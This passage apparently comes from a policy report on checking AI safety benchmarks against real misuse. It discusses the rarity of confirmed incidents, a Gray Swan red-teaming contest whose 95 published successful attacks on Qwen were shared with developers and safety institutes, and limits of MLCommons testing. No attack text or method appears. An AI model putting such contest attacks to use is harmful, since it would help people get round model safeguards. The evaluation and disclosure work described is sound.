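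Serious confirmed cases may be too rare to use for ranking models. If one model had two in a year and another had five, chance could easily explain the difference. Developers and governments may also disagree about what a case shows, as they did over Fable 5, so they would need to agree on the criteria for judging cases before the test.

Secrecy limits the testing that outsiders can do. Gray Swan's contest organisers published 95 successful attacks, all against Qwen, and none of them worked on any closed model. Ahmad and colleagues report that the organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full data to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. Either institute could therefore run a backtest and publish only the tau, the average error and the coverage, without revealing any attacks.

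MLCommons's benchmark currently tests open-weight models, and nobody has a complete record of how people misuse them. Developers of closed models have central records, but their terms of service may forbid this kind of testing. They would have to allow the tests and share their records before anyone could compare the benchmark's scores with real misuse.
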